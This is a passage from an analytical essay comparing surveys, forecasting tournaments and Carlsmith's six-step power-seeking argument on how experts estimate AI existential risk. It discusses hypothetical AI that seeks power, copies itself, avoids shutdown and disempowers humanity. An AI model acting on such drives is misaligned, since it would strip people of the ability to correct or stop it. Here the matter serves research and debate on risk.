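| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups differed least on self-preservation, even though the theory of instrumental convergence predicts such a drive. They differed much more on whether people could turn off AI systems and how soon human-level AI might arrive. (Field's definition was AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) So timing and control may explain more of safety researchers' greater worry than the theory does.

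The sample of safety researchers is too small to support much more than that. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven rated these statements. Changing one person's answer from 1 to 5 would raise the group's average by 0.57. Most of the safety researchers also came from the same Cambridge fellowship, which funded the study.

The link between familiarity and worry is fairly weak. People who knew "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The link looks stronger for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of those familiar with the term, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest, but that 15% is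 only three or four people.

The abstract also understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the share as 21%, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it.

Field did not ask respondents for the probability of a catastrophe. Whether someone thinks the risks are "overstated" depends partly on what they believe other people are saying. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might agree because they have read estimates of 50%, while another with the same estimate might disagree because their colleagues dismiss the subject.

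### What familiarity leaves out

Some of Field's respondents described models of AI risk that a vocabulary test would miss. One argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models have broad knowledge but no motives. Another expected harm to build up slowly through society, as fake news weakened people's shared view of the world, automation increased inequality and autonomous weapons led to more military confrontation. Both answers connect several claims without requiring knowledge of terms like "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

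Field took the safety terms from reviews of AI safety research, which is largely about what could go wrong and how to prevent it by technical means. The list contained no terms from regulation, security practice or accident investigation. Someone who knew a lot about these subjects, and had concluded that institutions would catch dangerous systems in time, could get a low score despite having a very detailed model. Part of the link between familiarity and worry may come from the choice of terms. A fairer test would include terms from several fields, including those that give people reasons to expect safety.

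AI Impacts' question about how much people had thought favours neither side in this way, but it doesn't show what they thought about. Someone who settled on a view after reading one book could choose "a lot", and so could someone who spent months working out how one failure might lead to another.

### Learning or selection

Grace and colleagues warn that their comparison is hard to interpret. They write that thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but that people may also think about AI risk a lot because they are already concerned. The same difficulty applies to Field's survey.

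Worried people may also be more likely to answer the survey. Critics, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, point to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, and that the median estimate for extinction is still 5% among those who had thought little about the subject. This is good evidence that highly worried respondents didn't produce the 5% median.

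The comparison between the two groups could still be biased. Suppose that half of all researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk are worried, and that the worried half are twice as likely to respond. Two thirds of the respondents in that group would then be worried. Researchers who have hardly thought about the subject have less reason to let their views decide whether they respond, so their results would be less distorted. The survey would then show a difference between the groups even if researchers in both were equally worried overall. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field.

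Field's survey included a small experiment that avoids part of this problem. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about systems with the wrong goals, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

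Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and very different passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to change. That may be true, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is little time to build a detailed model of AI risk.

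Newer surveys haven't settled the question. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The Harvard poll by Kestin and Soares has the same selection problem.

To separate learning from selection, a study would have to randomly assign who learns about AI risk. It could recruit AI researchers who have thought little about the subject and ask each to estimate the probability of catastrophe and describe the pathways to it they can think of and how these are connected. One group would then spend several days studying how AI could cause a catastrophe, a second would spend the same time studying how people might prevent one, and a third would spend it on an unrelated topic in AI. Everyone would answer the same questions again at the end and some months later.

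If a richer model raises estimates regardless of its content, both groups that studied AI risk should give higher probabilities than the third group. If the content matters more, estimates should rise in the group that studied catastrophe and fall in the group that studied prevention. The study would also have to be much larger than Field's. If the middle half of researchers' estimates runs from 1% to 20%, which fits the spread that Grace and colleagues report, a study that compared only the final answers would need about 220 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 5% versus 9%.

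## Specialists and superforecasters in a tournament and its follow-up

The surveys left open whether people worry about AI because they have learned more about it. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this question by bringing together people who disagreed and giving them time to change each other's minds. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters. In 2023 it asked 22 people with very different estimates of AI risk to work out why they disagreed. Low estimates hardly moved as people learned the arguments for concern, which suggests that unfamiliarity with those arguments was not the main reason the estimates were low.

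### Paying people to predict each other's forecasts

The tournament ran from June to October and covered AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons over four stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for people who wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

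The organisers paid forecasters for accurately predicting other people's forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for many decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had described this method, called reciprocal scoring, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* before the tournament began. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into teams at random. Each team estimates the probability of an event and also predicts the median of the other team's estimates. The organisers can check that prediction as soon as both teams have answered, and they reward the most accurate predictions. Suppose the penalty is the square of the error in percentage points, and the other team's median for some disaster is 3%. A prediction of 4% has a penalty of 1, and a prediction of 10% has a penalty of 49.

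This measures only how well people predict opinions, but the designers want it to reward careful thought about the disaster itself. The other team has the same question and the same incentive. If its members are thinking hard about the answer, the best way to predict what they will say is to think hard about it too. Everyone thinking hard is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can score better by being the only one to change strategy. But everyone writing 1% without thinking would also be an equilibrium, because anyone who expected the others to write 1% would score best by writing it too. Karger and colleagues therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical.

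Reciprocal scoring can't reward someone for being right when everyone else is wrong. A specialist may have good reasons for an estimate of 20% but expect the other team to settle on 2%. Predicting 2% will then earn the most, and predicting 20% will earn nothing, however accurate it is. A squared penalty also gives people little reason to be careful with very small probabilities. Predicting 0.1% when the median is 0.4% adds a penalty of only 0.09, although the two differ by a factor of four.

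In the tournament, people who predicted others' forecasts better also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may be because people tend to assume that others think as they do, in which case anyone whose own estimate was near the group's median would predict that median well without knowing more about the risk. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate.

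### How far apart the groups were

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the tournament's medians for AI. The nuclear figures below come from the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists in the subject | Superforecasters | Gap in log-odds |
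|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 1.8 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.1 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2.0 |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war when the gap is measured in percentage points. In log-odds, their gaps on extinction are almost the same for the two risks, because the specialists' median is between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both. So the reason AI specialists are more worried about extinction than superforecasters may have little to do with AI.

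People who gave higher probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear disasters. Knowledge of machine learning can hardly explain greater worry about nuclear war, but a general readiness to expect disaster could, and so could belonging to the same social circle. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Specialists also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), and those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

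The specialists also varied in expertise, and included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. One participant, Peter McCluskey, later reported not noticing anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. If McCluskey's impression was right, the 3% median mostly reflects the views of people who study AI risk rather than people who build AI systems. Including more machine learning researchers would not necessarily have lowered the median, though. Published AI researchers gave a median of 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although that question also counted permanent disempowerment.

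### Percentages or odds

The public's estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause, not only from AI, fell when the Institute changed the form of its question. The median among 912 college graduates went from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the Institute showed them ten examples of probabilities, from a coin toss to the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn baby will become US president, and asked for odds instead of percentages.

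The examples may have mattered because someone who has just read about a 1-in-10-million chance has a very small number in mind. The odds format may have mattered because people often see odds used for lotteries and other long shots, whereas percentages usually describe events that could easily go either way. Commenters on the Institute's announcement discussed how to separate the two effects. Researchers could show one group rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and another group everyday events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a six on a die.

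An Institute employee expects the form of the question to have less effect on the tournament's participants than on the public, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the public's median for AI moved by about 13 in log-odds, while the specialists' and superforecasters' medians for extinction are only 2.1 apart. An effect a sixth as large on one group, with none on the other, could alone produce a gap of this size.

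### Extreme forecasts about the long range

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the participants who were most worried about AI. These participants made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, probably meaning far from those of other participants, but their short-range forecasts were not unusually extreme. They also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk.

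Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Someone who forecasts next year's test scores for AI systems has good reason to look for mistakes because the answer will soon be public, while a forecast about 2100 carries little risk of embarrassment. This would also explain why four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The explanation resembles Tetlock's finding that experts with one big theory did especially badly on long-range questions.

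But the forecasts could also show this pattern even if nobody reasoned badly. Someone who believes that AI will be dangerous once it is far more capable than people, and that this will take a few decades, should give a high probability of catastrophe by 2100 and ordinary answers about the next two years. The tournament's results also fit this explanation, since the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators.

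This second explanation doesn't account for the overestimates of other people's forecasts, because someone can hold an unusual view for good reasons and still know that it is unusual. The worried participants may have expected their arguments to persuade more people, or they may mostly talk to people who share their concerns. In either case, they would have misjudged other people's opinions, which doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

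An experiment could vary how accountable people feel while keeping the date in the question the same. For example, the organisers could tell a random half of the participants that their reasoning about 2100 would be published under their real names and assessed by critics. If a lack of accountability makes forecasts extreme, this half should give more moderate ones.

### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.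 But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

The specialists were less surprised than the superforecasters by progress in AI. The Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in its summary of the results.

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
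|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

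The same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so they aren't independent tests. If we count them as a single test, the evidence favours the specialists' view of AI progress by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the tests were independent.

On climate technology, the specialists' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among specialists and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the specialists forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI. The AI specialists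 may have done better because they knew more about AI, or simply because they were inclined to expect rapid change in their own field.

Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of risk by 2100, but more informative questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.

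### Complaints that little arguing took place

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander explains that the organisers had hoped the two groups would converge on good forecasts by combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. He suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

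Several participants complained about the discussions. One wrote that people commented less as the tournament went on. Another described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then, the participant had forgotten the details of the forecast. A third wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements, and doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects. McCluskey admitted to being unprepared to explain why AI was "underhyped", having forgotten that intelligent people still thought recent advances were mostly hype.

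If these accounts are typical, the tournament shows that people didn't change their minds after a limited exchange of comments. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if they understood each other's models.

### Two months of argument about AI

The Institute designed the 2023 project partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. They also recruited 11 worried participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalist researchers with a good knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

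Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. Most also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

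| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians fell from 5.8 to 5.3 in log-odds, and much of that change had little to do with the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, which had become clearer after GPT-4's release that spring. One mentioned a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, one now thought an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason.

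The sceptics disagreed among themselves even more than the two groups disagreed with each other, at least in log-odds. Their final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000 and a difference of 9.9 in log-odds. People at the two ends of that range have very different views of the danger, even if both are sceptics compared with someone at 20%.

The project gave the sceptics something close to a course in the case for AI risk. They spent a median of 80 hours on it, and their median estimate rose by only 0.2 in log-odds. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments wasn't what kept their estimates low. Other people might respond more strongly, since the organisers had chosen these sceptics for their low estimates and their skill in defending them. At the Harvard book talk, most of the people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates after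 one evening.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't reliably change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who answered a question about whether their beliefs had changed, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Looking for a fact that would settle it

Participants also searched for cruxes, which in this project were questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best ones. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

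Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much this would help with one person from each group, whom they call Yael and Blake. Yael put the chance of existential catastrophe at 22.9%, and would move to 30.5% if the answer was yes and to 19.4% if it was no. Blake put it at 0.20% and would barely move either way. A yes would widen their disagreement to about 30 percentage points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance of a yes, so learning the answer would be expected to reduce their disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 points now to a little under 22 in 2030.

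The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake if the answer was yes, raising their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. Sceptics generally wanted to see AI systems with dangerous abilities before they worried much more, and didn't expect to see such systems by 2030.

The groups also paid attention to different people. The worried participants would lower their estimates considerably if well-known AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, became much less worried. That change would not affect the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics would learn more from superforecasters changing their minds. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whose judgment to trust, which more facts about AI might not settle.

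### Which outcome needs a long chain of events

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting. This observation comes closer than anything in the surveys to linking the detail of people's models to their risk estimates. However, it is an impression the researchers formed from reading and listening to the discussions. They did not count the steps in anyone's model or test whether people with longer arguments gave higher estimates.

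The sceptics also reasoned in steps. Several argued that extinction was unlikely because so many things would have to go wrong first. A worried participant, under the name Teshi, pointed out that sceptics tend to multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people tend to do the same with everything that must go right for it to survive.

Suppose a sceptic lists four conditions that must all hold for extinction, and a worried person lists four that must all hold for survival. If each person gives every condition a 50% chance, the sceptic's estimate of extinction is about 6% and the worried person's is about 94%. Which way an estimate moves when someone adds conditions therefore depends on the outcome they expect if the conditions don't all hold.

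The groups may not have fully understood this difference. In a survey at the end, each group could mostly list the other's main arguments, which Rosenberg and colleagues take as evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' list of the worried group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

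Another commenter argued that the worried group's arguments may have been longer because of the position they were defending. Nobody has ever built AI that is smarter than people, and no technology has ever killed everyone. Sceptics can point to this record, while anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, which usually takes several steps. If so, the worried group may not be especially fond of theory.

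A third commenter accepted this explanation but thought it made the worried group's estimates little more credible. The commenter said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had not persuaded a group of intelligent people chosen for their forecasting records. The commenter also suspected that worried people have more reason to fool themselves, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

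This is a good reason not to rely on any single chain of argument, but a weaker reason to accept an estimate as low as 0.12%, because applying the historical record to AI also takes judgment. The sceptics thought the most relevant lesson of history was that the world usually changes slowly. For the worried group, it was that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

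Rosenberg and colleagues suggest testing whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust them on other subjects. If they do, the difference between the groups is partly a general way of thinking. If worried people trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already believe. Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest testing whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately.

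### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. For each period, participants gave the probability that AI would cause at least one of three outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Worried group's median | Sceptics' median |
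|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. The last row implies that the worried group puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. That is a gap of 0.4 in log-odds, compared with 5.3 for existential catastrophe by 2100.

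This comparison changes both the outcome and the deadline. When the outcomes are broadened but the deadline stays at 2100, the gap is already down to 1.9. So in log-odds, about 70% of the narrowing comes from counting less severe outcomes and the rest from the later deadline. In percentage points, counting less severe outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the later deadline narrows it.

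The groups mostly agreed about how capable AI would become this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

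The sceptics had detailed reasons for expecting this to take so long. Some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, and robots might improve more slowly than software. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance, compared with the worried group's 4%, that powerful AI would stay largely unused because it cost too much or because societies decided against it. The earlier experiments would lead us to expect this from people whose models contain a lot of detail about what could delay or prevent a disaster.

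The groups' forecasts for the same set of outcomes were much closer for 3023 than for 2100. Karger and colleagues suggest that people make extreme forecasts when nobody will soon check them, but if that were the main cause of the disagreement, the groups should be at least as far apart about 3023. Different beliefs about how quickly AI will become dangerous explain this better, at least for these 22 people.

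## One six-step argument filled in by people with different expertise

The people in the 2023 project each used their own model of AI risk, so it is hard to tell exactly where their reasoning diverged. A report on power-seeking AI allows a closer comparison, because 12 reviewers and 21 superforecasters assigned their own probabilities to the six steps of its argument. Their overall risk estimates still ranged from nearly zero to above 77%. The superforecasters who were also AI experts did not give higher estimates than the other superforecasters, but they disagreed more among themselves.

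### The six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates how likely it is that, by 2070, people will lose control of AI systems that then permanently disempower humanity. It defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

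| Premise | What must happen by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
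| High-impact failures | Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the reduction comes from alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the two premises at 40%. On alignment, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But it may be much easier to build one that doesn't seek power in the situations it will actually encounter, and testing should reveal many problems before release. On disempowerment, a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, would still be very far from humanity losing control of its future.

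Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the 5% for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, and doesn't consider the 5% stable. Using low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to above 10%, without new figures for the premises. Doubling the probability of disempowerment to 80% would be enough for that increase.

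### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers. The table below shows the total each reviewer stated and the product calculated from that reviewer's probabilities for the premises.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
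|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
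| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | above 99% | 50% | no answer | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
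| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Soares, who gave the Harvard book talk, based the stated total on a three-step version of the argument and filled in the six steps only as a check.

Profession predicts these totals poorly. Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace are all academic philosophers, yet the highest of their totals is 600,000 times the lowest. The two anonymous reviewers, who both had technical jobs, gave some of the lower totals, while Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gave 9%. The argument depends heavily on how companies and governments would respond to dangerous systems, and technical knowledge may not help much in predicting their response.

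The product of Soares's six probabilities is about three million times Thorstad's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 900 on alignment difficulty, 190 on disempowerment, and about 18 on the other four premises combined. Thorstad wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent.

Among the eight other reviewers who answered every question, no single premise explains most of the variation in the product of each reviewer's six probabilities. On a logarithmic scale, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about a quarter of that variation, timelines for a fifth, high-impact failures for a sixth, catastrophe for a tenth and incentives for almost none.

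Reviewers with nearly opposite models could reach the same overall estimate. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone could build such systems by 2070, but very likely that the systems would do great damage if they were hard to align. The software engineer was almost sure that people could build them, but expected early warnings to prevent serious damage.

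Under these two models, progress in AI should change the risk estimate by very different amounts. If both reviewers became certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the software engineer's only to 2.5%. Carlsmith's original 5% would rise to 8%. AI has advanced a great deal since these reviews, so the totals that depended on long timelines are probably the most out of date.

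People disagree about high-impact failures and disempowerment partly because they draw the line between them in different places. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. Someone who believes this should give disempowerment a high probability once such damage has happened, even if they think the damage itself very unlikely. The software engineer's estimates fit this pattern, with 10% for high-impact failures and 90% for disempowerment, which multiply to 9%. Carlsmith's 65% and 40% multiply to 26%.

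Soares also expects society to fail to act on any warning it gets. Soares predicted that governments wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after the Covid pandemic did about $10 trillion of damage. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less harm. Carlsmith thinks an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it could lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. They disagree here about which past disasters are the best guide, not about how machine learning works.

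The reviewers may also have understood the same six premises differently, so they may not all have been estimating the same thing. Open Philanthropy warned them in its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that some of the claims were imprecise, and asked only for a loose sense of what they thought. The computer scientist may have misread the last premise, and one superforecaster later gave two sets of answers for two meanings of "strategic awareness".

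### The multi-stage objection

Soares and Kokotajlo worried that the six-step format makes the total too low. According to Soares, someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability around 50%. Six such steps multiply to 1.6% and three multiply to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, so Soares suspected it came mostly from the format.

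Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of all six steps, however strongly they are correlated, if each estimate correctly assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The objection is that people don't make that assumption properly. When they estimate the fifth step, they may picture today's world, even though the world would be very different after the first four steps. They may also be reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 98%.

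Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and someone who multiplies these three figures gets a 12.5% chance that all three happen. The correct answer is 36.5%. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance.

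Soares thinks Nate Silver made this mistake about Donald Trump in 2015. He also thinks later steps should often have very high probabilities, because if the first several predictions on a list have come true, whoever wrote the list probably understood something important.

Soares proposes that people list what must go right as well as what must go wrong. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who care about solving it. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Teshi noticed the same difference in approach between the sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 project. Carlsmith replied to Soares that this calculation assumes humanity needs all three, which is far from certain. For instance, people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years.

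Carlsmith also replied more generally that some events really do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery, and that splitting such an event into steps gives a better estimate than guessing its overall probability. If a common cause links the steps, it can be made a separate premise. For example, Silver could have first asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith also doubted that all the steps in the AI argument are strongly linked, because how soon advanced AI arrives seems largely unrelated to how hard it is to align.

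A direct estimate may be more biased than a step-by-step one. Carlsmith points out that someone who estimates the total in one go, or from very few premises, can overlook how many things have to happen. The conjunction effect makes this more likely. A commenter on Carlsmith's post about the reviews adds that leaving a necessary condition out of an argument amounts to giving it a probability of 100%. But the commenter also notes that ten trivial conditions at 99% each would lower an estimate by about a tenth, so adding conditions without limit causes errors too.

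To check for this kind of bias, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because Carlsmith already knew the answer from the longer version and was trying to be consistent.

### Comparing the products with the totals

Nine reviewers other than Soares gave all six probabilities and a total. Eight of those totals are within one percentage point of the product of the six probabilities. The exception is Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to about 44% but whose stated total was 65%. In a comment on Carlsmith's post, Kokotajlo attributes the higher figure to the multi-stage problem.

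The eight matches don't show that the other reviewers were free of the bias, since they may have just multiplied their answers. Garfinkel did, and was surprised to get only 0.4%, having expected "closer to a couple percent". Garfinkel accepted that the format might have lowered the figure, even if the argument does need many things to be true. Soares knew about the bias and still got a lower total from six steps (69%) than from three (77%).

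Soares, Kokotajlo and Garfinkel all got a higher figure with fewer steps or none, as Soares's objection would lead us to expect. In log-odds, the increase was 0.4 for Soares, 0.9 for Kokotajlo and about 1.6 for Garfinkel. But the reviewers' totals span more than 16 in log-odds. The format may have changed some people's estimates severalfold, but it can't explain why Soares and Thorstad differ by a factor of millions.

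### Superforecasters with and without AI expertise

The reviewers differed in forecasting skill as well as in knowledge. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for reviews by superforecasters, ten of whom described themselves as AI experts and eleven of whom didn't. Comparing these two groups is the closest available test of what AI expertise adds when forecasting skill is roughly the same. The medians below come from the answers each superforecaster gave alone in September 2022.

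| | AI experts (10) | Others (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 90% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 14% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 14% | 10% |
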